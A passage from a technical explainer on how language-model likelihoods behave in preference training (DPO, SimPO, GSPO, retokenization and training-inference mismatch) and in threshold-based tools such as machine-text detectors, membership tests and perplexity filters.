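where γ is the lead that the preferred response should have. If the preferred response averages −1.0 nats per token and the rejected one −1.2, the difference is 0.2 whether they have 100 tokens or 200. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 without making responses substantially longer.

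SimPO avoids the choice of a reference model, but its score depends on the tokenizer, as any per-token average does. If another tokenizer splits the same two responses into 25% more tokens and their total log-likelihoods stay the same, the averages become −0.80 and −0.96. The difference shrinks from 0.2 to 0.16, so settings of β and γ that suit one model may not suit another. The tokenizer can also favour one response within a pair. A response full of long numbers may have many tokens that are easy to predict, which improves its average for the same total. Without a reference model, the loss also has no term that keeps the model close to where it started.

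### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The last row of the DPO table has the same loss as the second, although the preferred response's probability has fallen to e^(−5), or 0.7%, of what the reference gives it. The losses match because the rejected response's probability has fallen even further. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected responses in test data fell sharply after DPO. Common preference datasets make this more likely. In UltraFeedback, for example, several models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks the better answer, so the two responses are often similar. Training that lowers the likelihood of one can then also lower the likelihood of the other.

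The lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair, and the loss doesn't control which ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* tested this with one prompt and single-token answers. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the preferred one. For instance, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" much more likely. In a larger test, training Llama 3 8B to prefer some refusals of harmful requests over others lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

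Displacement can be harmless, since the probability may move to other good answers. The paper recommends removing pairs whose responses the model represents very similarly. Developers should also track the likelihood of preferred responses during training, because the DPO loss alone can't distinguish the second row of the table from the last.

### The KL penalty and the importance ratio

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Two likelihood comparisons keep the process stable.

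The KL penalty compares the model with a reference model and subtracts the difference from the reward:

penalized reward = reward − β × (log π(response) − log π_ref(response)).

The term in brackets, averaged over the model's own responses, is the KL divergence from the reference. As in DPO, the total for a whole response is meaningful even if the two models use different tokenizers, but applying the penalty token by token requires both models to split the text into the same tokens. The total also grows with length. At β = 0.1 and a difference of 0.02 nats per token, a 100-token answer loses 0.2 points of reward and a 1,000-token answer loses 2.0. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the 1,000-token answer has a net reward of −1 even when it is correct.

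The importance ratio allows training on responses from a slightly older version of the model. For each token,

ratio = π_new(token) / π_old(token),

given the same text before it. The trainer multiplies the ratio by the response's advantage, which measures how much better its score was than that of other responses to the same prompt. If the old model gave a token 0.50 and the new one gives it 0.55, the ratio is 1.1. Many algorithms stop rewarding further increases once the ratio passes a limit such as 1.2, so that one batch can't change the model too much.

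### Tokenizing the text again

Both comparisons assume that the trainer receives the tokens the model produced. Many training systems pass on only the text, and the trainer tokenizes it again. Models sometimes generate non-canonical token sequences, so the new tokens can differ from the originals.

If the toy model from the section on string probability writes "ab" as the tokens "a, b", their joint probability is 0.03. If the trainer then retokenizes the text as the single token "ab", the probability is 0.50. Dividing this by the value recorded during generation gives a ratio of about 17, although the model hasn't changed. With the usual upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio, a good response then has no effect on training, while a bad response counts about 17 times as much because the upper limit doesn't apply to bad responses. If the KL penalty uses an identical copy of the model as the reference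 but scores the single token with it, the penalty becomes log(0.03/0.50) = −2.8 nats, which rewards the model for writing an odd token sequence.

Recomputing the old probability on the new tokens brings the ratio back to 1, but training still adjusts the probabilities of tokens that the model never chose. To measure this effect, Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, computed two training updates from the same batch of eight responses, one with the original tokens and one after splitting some tokens in two without changing the text. They divided the difference between these updates by the difference between updates from two separate batches. A result of 1 would mean that splitting the tokens changes the update as much as using a different batch does.

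For a small Qwen model learning addition, splitting one random token per response, or about one in 25, gave 0.56. Splitting an early token gave 0.72, and splitting a late one gave 0.43. Splitting a third of the tokens gave 0.95. The changes pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so averaging over a few batches wouldn't remove them.

Dong and Qin also prove, for a simplified model, that no reweighting can remove the effect. For example, a model that can write only "aa", "ab", "ba" or "bb" might write "ab". If each text is one token, an update that raises the score of "ab" lowers the other three scores in proportion to their probabilities, which changes the ratio between the probabilities of "ba" and "bb" unless they were equally likely. If each letter is a token, the update doesn't change the predictions after "b", so that ratio stays the same. Only weights of zero make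 the two updates agree. The proof assumes a separate table of probabilities for each tokenizer, so it doesn't directly cover neural networks.

In practice, retokenizing a model's responses changes far fewer tokens than these experiments did. Dong and Qin checked four models in three settings and found differences in up to 5.2% of responses but no more than 0.08% of tokens. Most of the differences came from merging tokens that the model had written separately. Their experiments changed at least 3% of tokens, nearly 40 times the 0.08% maximum.

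The effect on the finished model is uncertain even at much higher rates. Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on the same mathematics responses, splitting 10% of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model trained on the original tokens did better in 14 pairs. Its average advantage across all 18 was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. Their planned analysis excluded two pairs and found a clear advantage of 2.9 points for the original tokens, but they give that result less weight because the exclusion rule favoured those tokens.

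Saving the original tokens for the trainer avoids the mismatch, but this is harder for agents, which often run in existing software that returns text or structured tool calls instead of tokens. *Polar* (2026) solves the problem by copying the model's tokens from the server that generated them. It tokenizes only the text that came from elsewhere and excludes that text from the loss. *ProRL Agent* (2026) also carries the original tokens through every turn of a conversation. With agents, the text itself can also change. When Dong and Qin rebuilt nine example tool calls from their structured form, the text came out different every time.

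### Two programs, one set of weights

The probabilities can differ even when the tokens are identical. Most developers generate responses with one program, built for speed, and train with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs use different low-level code, add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same token even with the same weights. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found cases where even the most probable token differed between the two.

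Small errors can add up over long responses. If the trainer's log-probability is 0.001 nats too high at each of 1,000 tokens, the probability of the whole response is too high by a factor of 2.7. Errors in random directions would mostly cancel, typically leaving it off by a factor of about 1.03. In either case, the trainer treats the responses as its own model's output even though they come from a slightly different distribution.

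*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches each source of the mismatch with a remedy:

| Source | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Rounding and low-level code | More precise number formats (FP16), or code whose results don't depend on the batch |
| Generation with older weights | Update the generating program more often, or limit how old its weights can be |
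| Sampling that drops unlikely tokens | Record the probabilities actually used to draw the tokens |

The last row is easy to overlook. Suppose a model gives a token a probability of 0.57, and the sampler keeps only the most likely tokens, which together have a probability of 0.95. The chance of drawing the token is then 0.57/0.95 = 0.60. A trainer that receives 0.57 instead of 0.60 will compute a ratio 5% too high.

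Truncated importance sampling partly corrects the remaining error by multiplying each token's contribution by the capped ratio of the trainer's probability to the generator's. It adjusts for the probability of each token given the text before it, but not for the probability of that earlier text. It also assumes that both programs scored the same tokens, so it can't correct for a change in tokenization.

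Researchers disagree about how much of the mismatch is numerical. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* finds that the numerical part stays roughly constant during training, while another part changes with the model. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch arises from the optimization itself and worsens as updates get noisier. Its method lowers the learning rate when the average response length suddenly rises, which it found to be an early sign of instability. This kept training stable and gave better results than importance sampling with a constant learning rate. Both accounts can be true, since a fixed rounding error may do little harm until the model becomes sensitive to it.

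### Ratios for whole responses

Another way to reduce the influence of single tokens is to use one ratio for the entire response. The plain product of the token ratios is too unstable. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes just 1% more likely, the product is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Zheng, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the geometric mean instead:

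ratio = (π_new(response) / π_old(response))^(1 / number of tokens).

In the example, this gives 1.01. A large error at one token has little effect, because the method averages that token's log ratio with those of 999 others. Zheng and colleagues report that GSPO made training more stable than token-level ratios did, especially for mixture-of-experts models. These models use only some of their parts for each token, and a small update can change which parts they use, abruptly shifting individual token probabilities.

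GSPO doesn't make training independent of the tokenizer. Dong and Qin measured how much splitting tokens changed the training update, on a scale where 0 means no change. When they trained a small add-on to the model, the change was 0.950 with GSPO's ratio and 0.956 with token-level ratios. When they trained all the weights, GSPO's ratio made more difference, lowering the change from 0.870 to 0.767.

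The exponent also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose an update raises a response's log-likelihood by 1 nat. The ratio is 1.010 if the tokenizer splits the response into 100 tokens, and 1.020 if it splits it into 50. A limit of 1.015 would stop further increases with 50 tokens but not with 100, although the probability of the text has changed by the same amount. Dividing by the number of bytes instead would remove this difference between tokenizers, but long and short responses would still count differently. Dong and Qin cite a 2026 proof by Ding and colleagues that, when only the final answer earns a reward, no weighting by length can both leave the training signal unbiased and treat all lengths alike.

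## What goes wrong when a monitor sets a threshold on likelihood?

A monitor uses likelihoods to make a yes-or-no decision about a text, such as whether a chatbot wrote a student's essay. A scoring model computes the text's likelihood, and the monitor converts it into a score, usually the average per token or a ratio involving a second model. If the score passes a cutoff, the monitor flags the text.

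A cutoff's false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary texts it flags, and its detection rate is the share of target texts it flags. A looser cutoff raises both. Developers typically pick a false-alarm rate they can accept, score a sample of ordinary texts, and set the cutoff so that it flags that share of the sample. The cutoff can be relied on to give that rate only with the same scorer and the same kind of text.

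### Why a cutoff does not carry over

Suppose a detector flags a text as machine-written if its loss is below 3.2 bits per token. The 1,000-byte text from the section on units has a loss of 3.0 bits per token under model A and 3.5 under model B. The detector flags the text when A is the scorer but not when B is, even though B assigns the whole text a higher likelihood. Measuring loss per token causes this error, and converting the cutoff to bits per byte removes it. Since A splits the text into 250 tokens, the cutoff becomes 0.80 bits per byte, and the text's loss is below that under both models.

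Differences in training corpora still affect scores after conversion to bits per byte. Suppose one scorer assigns 0.5 bits per byte to ordinary code and 0.9 to ordinary prose, while another assigns 0.6 and 0.8. A monitor that flags text below 0.85 would flag the prose with the second scorer but not with the first. No single adjustment to the cutoff makes the scorers agree, because the second scorer's cutoff would have to be 0.1 higher for code and 0.1 lower for prose.

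Differences in calibration between scorers can lower one text's bits per token and raise another's. Suppose a well-calibrated scorer always gives its top choice for the next token a probability of 0.80, an overconfident scorer gives the same token 0.98, and both give the remaining probability to one alternative. A text that always follows the top choice averages 0.32 bits per token under the calibrated scorer and 0.03 under the overconfident one. A text that follows it 80% of the time averages 0.72 and 1.15. A monitor that flags texts below 0.8 bits per token would flag both texts with the calibrated scorer, but only the text that always follows the top choice with the overconfident one.

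In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their detection method on 4,000 texts after replacing the scoring model, the base version of Falcon-7B, with its post-trained version, which uses the same tokenizer. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detection rate fell from 80% to 59%, even though they set a new cutoff for the new model. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a similar result for scores that flag doubtful claims, where moving a cutoff to another scoring method did much more harm than moving it to another dataset.

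Text length matters even when the scorer stays the same, because an average over few tokens varies more than an average over many. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive the effect for a score that averages over tokens. If a cutoff has a false-alarm rate of 5% on texts of n₀ tokens, its rate on texts of n tokens is about

1 − Φ(1.645 × √(n / n₀)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the average human score and the cutoff at the original length. For a cutoff set at 200 tokens and used at 10, the distance shrinks to 0.37 standard deviations, and the formula gives 36%. Janga and Zhan measured 29% for Binoculars, a two-model detector described below.

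The formula assumes that the average human score doesn't change with length. This holds for Binoculars but not for plain log-likelihood, because the first tokens of a text have little context and are harder to predict. GPT-2's average loss on human text was 3.46 nats per token for 200-token passages and 5.48 for 10-token passages. A log-likelihood detector flags texts with a low loss, and few short texts had a loss low enough to be flagged. Its false-alarm rate fell to 1%, but it would have missed nearly all short machine-written texts.

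Some of the change for Binoculars may come from the corpus, because news made up a third of the shorter passages but only 2.5% of those with 200 tokens. At 100 tokens, the formula predicts a false-alarm rate of 12%, but the measured rate was 19%.

### Detecting machine-written text

Language models usually write words they give a high probability, so the simplest detector flags text with a high average log-likelihood. *DetectGPT* (2023) instead uses one model to rewrite small parts of a passage and another to score the original and the rewrites. Machine-written text tends to be near a local peak of the scoring model's log-likelihood, so most changes lower it. For human text, the average difference in log-likelihood between the original and its rewrites is close to zero.

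On news articles, this raised the AUROC for separating machine-written from human-written text by more than 0.1 over the best earlier method of its kind. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) made the method faster by comparing each token with its alternatives at the same position instead of scoring many rewrites.

Binoculars, which Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, deals with a different weakness of plain likelihood. An unusual prompt leads to unusual text, whoever writes it. Their example is a GPT-4 passage about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Its perplexity was well above the average for human writing, because the detector doesn't see the prompt that explains the odd subject. Binoculars therefore divides by the loss one would expect from a machine at the same points in the text:

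score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity.

At each position, the log cross-perplexity averages the second model's code length, −log p₂(v), over every token v in the vocabulary, weighted by the first model's probabilities p₁(v). It then takes the mean over all positions. The Binoculars score is the log-perplexity divided by the log cross-perplexity. The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20 and a score of 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0. Scores below the cutoff of 0.901 indicate a machine, so Binoculars correctly classified the passage as machine-written.

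The average multiplies the two models' numbers for the same token at the same position, so Binoculars needs two models that share a tokenizer, for the same reason ordinary distillation does. Hans and colleagues used Falcon-7B and its post-trained version. *SPADE* (2026) also tests pairs from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 series, each made up of a base model and its post-trained version, and each new pair needs its own cutoff.

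Dividing by the cross-perplexity removes much of the effect of a difficult subject, but not the effect of memorization. The US Constitution scored 0.76 because models have seen it many times, and 3 of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested fell on the machine-written side of the cutoff.

In 2024, Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. This result is now mainly of historical interest.

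### False alarms on non-native writers

Hans et al. cite a 2023 study by Liang et al. in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) judged the evidence for such a bias insufficient at the time but considered the bias plausible, because writers who keep to standard phrasing produce text with lower perplexity.

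Later results depend on the detector. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a forum for people learning English, both before and after someone corrected the grammar. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on more than 100,000 documents that non-native speakers had submitted to an editing service before 2023. Plain log-likelihood flagged 99.8% of them, Fast-DetectGPT 25.2% and Binoculars 0.0%.

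These rates don't show which detector is fairest. Park and colleagues converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a cutoff of 0.5 for every detector, so the 99.8% may reflect the conversion as much as the writing. They also included no machine-written texts, so a low false-alarm rate could mean only that the cutoff flags little or nothing.

Comparing each document with its edited version gives stronger evidence, because the author and content stay the same. Professional editing by native speakers raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-alarm rate from 25.2% to 31.6%. Non-native phrasing alone can't explain the increase, so the detector must also respond to polished writing.

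### Tests on newer models

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. They set each detector's cutoff for a false-alarm rate of 1% on human abstracts. Some of the detection rates were:

| Rewriting model | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
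|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 8.5% | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8 | 7.6% | 3.4% |
| Median of all 23 | 4.3% | 2.5% |

Suppose a journal receives 10,000 abstracts and a model has rewritten 1,000 of them. At the median rate, Binoculars would flag 25 of the rewritten abstracts and 90 of the human-written ones, so 78% of the flagged abstracts would be human-written.

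The low rate for GPT-4 shows that the kind of text matters as well as how new the model is. A rewritten abstract keeps much of the human author's content, which probably makes it harder to detect than text written from scratch. But the model also matters when the kind of text stays the same. In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), at a false-alarm rate of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT detected 81% of news texts by Llama-2-13B and 2% of those by GPT-5-Chat. In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026), DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.51 on text from six older models, which is hardly better than guessing.

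The assumption that machine text has a higher likelihood than human text can also fail. When Tang and colleagues scored texts with Falcon-7B, GPT-OSS-120B's outputs usually had a higher average log-likelihood than human texts (AUROC 0.78), but outputs from GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model in the same series, almost always had a lower one (AUROC 0.03). A single cutoff on log-likelihood therefore can't detect both models' outputs.

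Context perturbation discrepancy (CPD) uses one model to predict each token twice, once from the full preceding text and once from only the previous token. It measures how much the longer context raises the token's log-probability, then subtracts the expected increase implied by the model's own predictions, which is the KL divergence between the two predictions. Because both predictions come from one model, CPD doesn't have to reconcile different vocabularies.

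Tang and colleagues set each method's cutoff on one benchmark, GEN, aiming for 5% false alarms, and kept it fixed on the other two:

| Method | GEN: false alarms, detections | DetectRL-X: false alarms, detections | HART: false alarms, detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 5.4%, 9.9% | 3.9%, 6.9% | 6.0%, 23.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 3.9%, 25.5% | 24.9%, 49.2% | 3.7%, 83.0% |
| Binoculars | 3.8%, 22.8% | 30.2%, 57.1% | 6.6%, 86.4% |
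| CPD | 3.8%, 77.7% | 7.0%, 70.4% | 3.5%, 91.7% |

Binoculars' false-alarm rate rose about eightfold on DetectRL-X with the same two models and cutoff. Plain log-likelihood kept a steady false-alarm rate but detected very little machine writing. CPD did best, though its cutoff also shifted between languages. CPD wrongly flagged 11.8% of human writing in Spanish and found only 21% of machine writing in Russian.

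Asking a language model directly whether a person or an AI wrote a text is now a simpler alternative to a likelihood cutoff. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon judged prose correctly in 94% to 95% of cases, with almost no false alarms, which is about as good as detectors trained for the task.

### Was the text in the training corpus?

A membership test is meant to determine whether a text was in a model's training corpus. Researchers use these tests to study privacy and to find contaminated test sets. The simplest version flags texts with a low loss, but a low loss may only mean that the text is easy to predict.

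*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a correction that subtracts the loss of a smaller reference model that has memorized little. This cancels the entropy of the text. Suppose the loss on a document is 600 bits for the model under test and 700 bits for the reference. The larger model's loss may be 90 bits lower on any document of this kind simply because it is a better model, which would leave only 10 bits as evidence that it was trained on this one. The difference also shrinks if the reference model was trained on the same document.

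*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) also compares GPT-2's log-perplexity with the size of the text after compression with zlib, a file compressor. Zlib has no training corpus or tokenizer to match. It mainly shortens strings that repeat within the text, so the comparison corrects for repetitive text but not for common phrases.

Min-K%, a method from 2023, averages the log-likelihoods of only the least probable tokens, for example the lowest 20%, because an unseen text is more likely to contain a few very improbable tokens. The score depends heavily on the tokenizer. Models A and B from the first section give the word "tokenization" the same probability, but its least probable token has a surprisal of 4 bits with model A and 2 bits with model B.

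Many reported successes at detecting training data came from flawed test sets. WikiMIA, for example, uses older Wikipedia articles as members of the training corpus and articles from after 2023 as non-members. Newer text is harder to predict even for a model that has memorized nothing. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that membership tests performed much better when the non-members were newer than the members, and that thresholds chosen on such data detected the text's date instead of its membership.

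*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) confirmed this by running Min-K% on two sets of Wikipedia text that were both outside the training corpus, one of them from after 2023. The method still separated them. Other researchers left out the language model altogether:

- *SoK* (2024) trained a classifier that sees only which words a text contains. It separated members from non-members in every released dataset whose texts researchers had collected after the model's training.
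- *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that such methods, with no access to the model, even did better than the published membership tests. Besides dates, it blames small differences in how researchers collected the two sets.

A fair test needs members and non-members from the same source and period. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes them from the training data of models whose developers have published both that data and intermediate checkpoints. For a given checkpoint, the members are texts used in training just before it, and the non-members are texts used just after. Both come from the same collection, so a method that ignores the model should do no better than chance.

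This is possible only for open models. For a closed model, a low loss on one document is weak evidence that the document was in the training corpus, unless the model has a clearly higher loss on similar documents that it can't have seen.

### Filtering prompts and training documents

Filters usually flag text with high perplexity, the opposite of what detectors flag. An operator might use one to block strange prompts, and a developer might use one to remove garbled pages from a corpus.

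*Beyond AUROC* (2026) used 200 prompts from a curated collection to set cutoffs for several prompt filters, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. On prompts from real users, a filter that measured perplexity in short windows had a rate above 5% with all four models tested. Another filter, which used signals from inside the model, had rates of 11.6% to 27.2%. With cutoffs set on 200 prompts, chance could plausibly explain a rate of about 8%, but not rates this high. Real users' prompts are less tidy than curated ones, so the filters flagged ordinary use.

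The benefit of filtering training documents by likelihood depends on how noisy the corpus is. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), keeping only the documents with the lowest perplexity helped both model sizes tested on OSCAR, a noisy web corpus. On the cleaner C4, it helped only the larger model, which had 4.2 billion parameters. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) cites a comparison in which a simple trained text classifier beat all the heavier filters based on language models.

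A perplexity filter can't distinguish bad text from text that was rare in the scorer's corpus. With BLOOM as the scorer, a cutoff of 1.2 bits per character would keep most of the French text that Chirkova and colleagues measured but remove much of the Basque and nearly all of the tweets, however well written. A filter using the C4 model in *Paloma* would have rejected nearly all LaTeX-heavy scientific papers.

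The same problem occurs with dialects. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher, measured perplexity on tweets in African American English and on tweets from a comparison group of white users. Perplexity was higher on the African American English tweets at every model size. Larger models improved on both groups at about the same rate, so using a larger scorer wouldn't close the gap. If developers remove such text from a corpus and use a model trained on the rest as the next filter, the gap could grow.

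Other kinds of filter may have the same problem. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that trained classifiers may remove good text in dialect, and *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that C4's list of blocked words removed a disproportionate amount of African American English.

The unit used to measure likelihood can reverse which language a filter removes. GPT-2's perplexity was 49.8 on English and 9.5 on Russian, so a filter that rejects perplexity above 40 would remove the English and keep the Russian, even though GPT-2 predicts Russian badly.

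Code often has a very low loss per character because so much of it is predictable. A filter that removes very predictable text to avoid repetition could therefore remove good code from a mixed corpus. *SynthCoder* (2025) discards the 5% of its code examples with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest. It sets both limits within a collection of code, so code is compared only with other code.

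### Which repairs help

Ratios and differences between scores correct for the difficulty of a text, which a fixed limit on a single model's loss can't do, but they don't ensure that a cutoff chosen on one set of texts will work on another. Binoculars uses a ratio, and its false-alarm rate still rose from 3.8% to 30.2% when the texts changed.

Setting a separate cutoff for each scorer and kind of text addresses that problem. To allow 5% false alarms, Janga and Zhan take human passages of one length, sort their scores, and put the cutoff at the 95th percentile, with a small correction for sample size. With 1,000 passages, the cutoff is the 951st lowest score. This method works for scores with any distribution, and it brought the average false-alarm rate to 5.0% at every length from 10 to 200 tokens.

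The false-alarm guarantee covers only the mixture of texts in the sample. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood cutoff for the mixture flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages. Setting separate cutoffs for narrower categories helps, but each category needs enough examples. With only 100 human passages, a cutoff meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate had a real rate of anywhere from about 2% to 10%. *IdeaLens* (2026) therefore sets a cutoff only where the expected number of false alarms in the sample is at least 25, so a 0.25% limit for one format requires 10,000 human documents. It also remeasures the false-alarm rate on each new test set.

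A monitor that combines several detectors also needs a cutoff for the combined result. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors, one for each model, and set each to a false-alarm rate of 1%. When they flagged an abstract if any detector flagged it, the combined rate rose to 11.9%. They then put the 23 scores on a common scale and applied a single cutoff to the highest, which lowered the rate to 1.1% and still caught a median of 99.3% of the rewritten abstracts.

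Like recalibration, a new cutoff can't add information that the score lacks. At 10 tokens, log-likelihood flagged 4.8% of human passages and 3.7% of machine passages, which is no better than flagging at random. Evaluations should therefore report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, measured on the kind of text the monitor will see. An AUROC alone can hide the problem because it averages over many cutoffs nobody would use. RADAR, a trained detector in Nakajima and Mizuno's study, had an AUROC of 0.90 on Llama 4 Maverick's rewrites but detected only 17% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate.

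If the detection rate is too low, the monitor should give no verdict. Janga and Zhan tested this rule for each text length. When they required a detection rate of at least 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens qualified. They estimate that log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to reach a detection rate of 80%.

Finally, developers have to test a monitor again when either the scoring model or the models it monitors change, because past success is a poor guide to how well it will work afterwards. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on all of a company's earlier models and tested them on its next one. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new models, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. In *SnapJudge* (2026), detection rates on scientific text fell for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, then clearly improved after retraining with 1,150 passages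 from the two models.

When a new chatbot appears, the monitor's developers mainly need samples of its writing to measure the detection rate, because the scores of existing human texts stay the same. If they switch to a new scoring model, every score changes, so they also need human texts to reset the cutoff.
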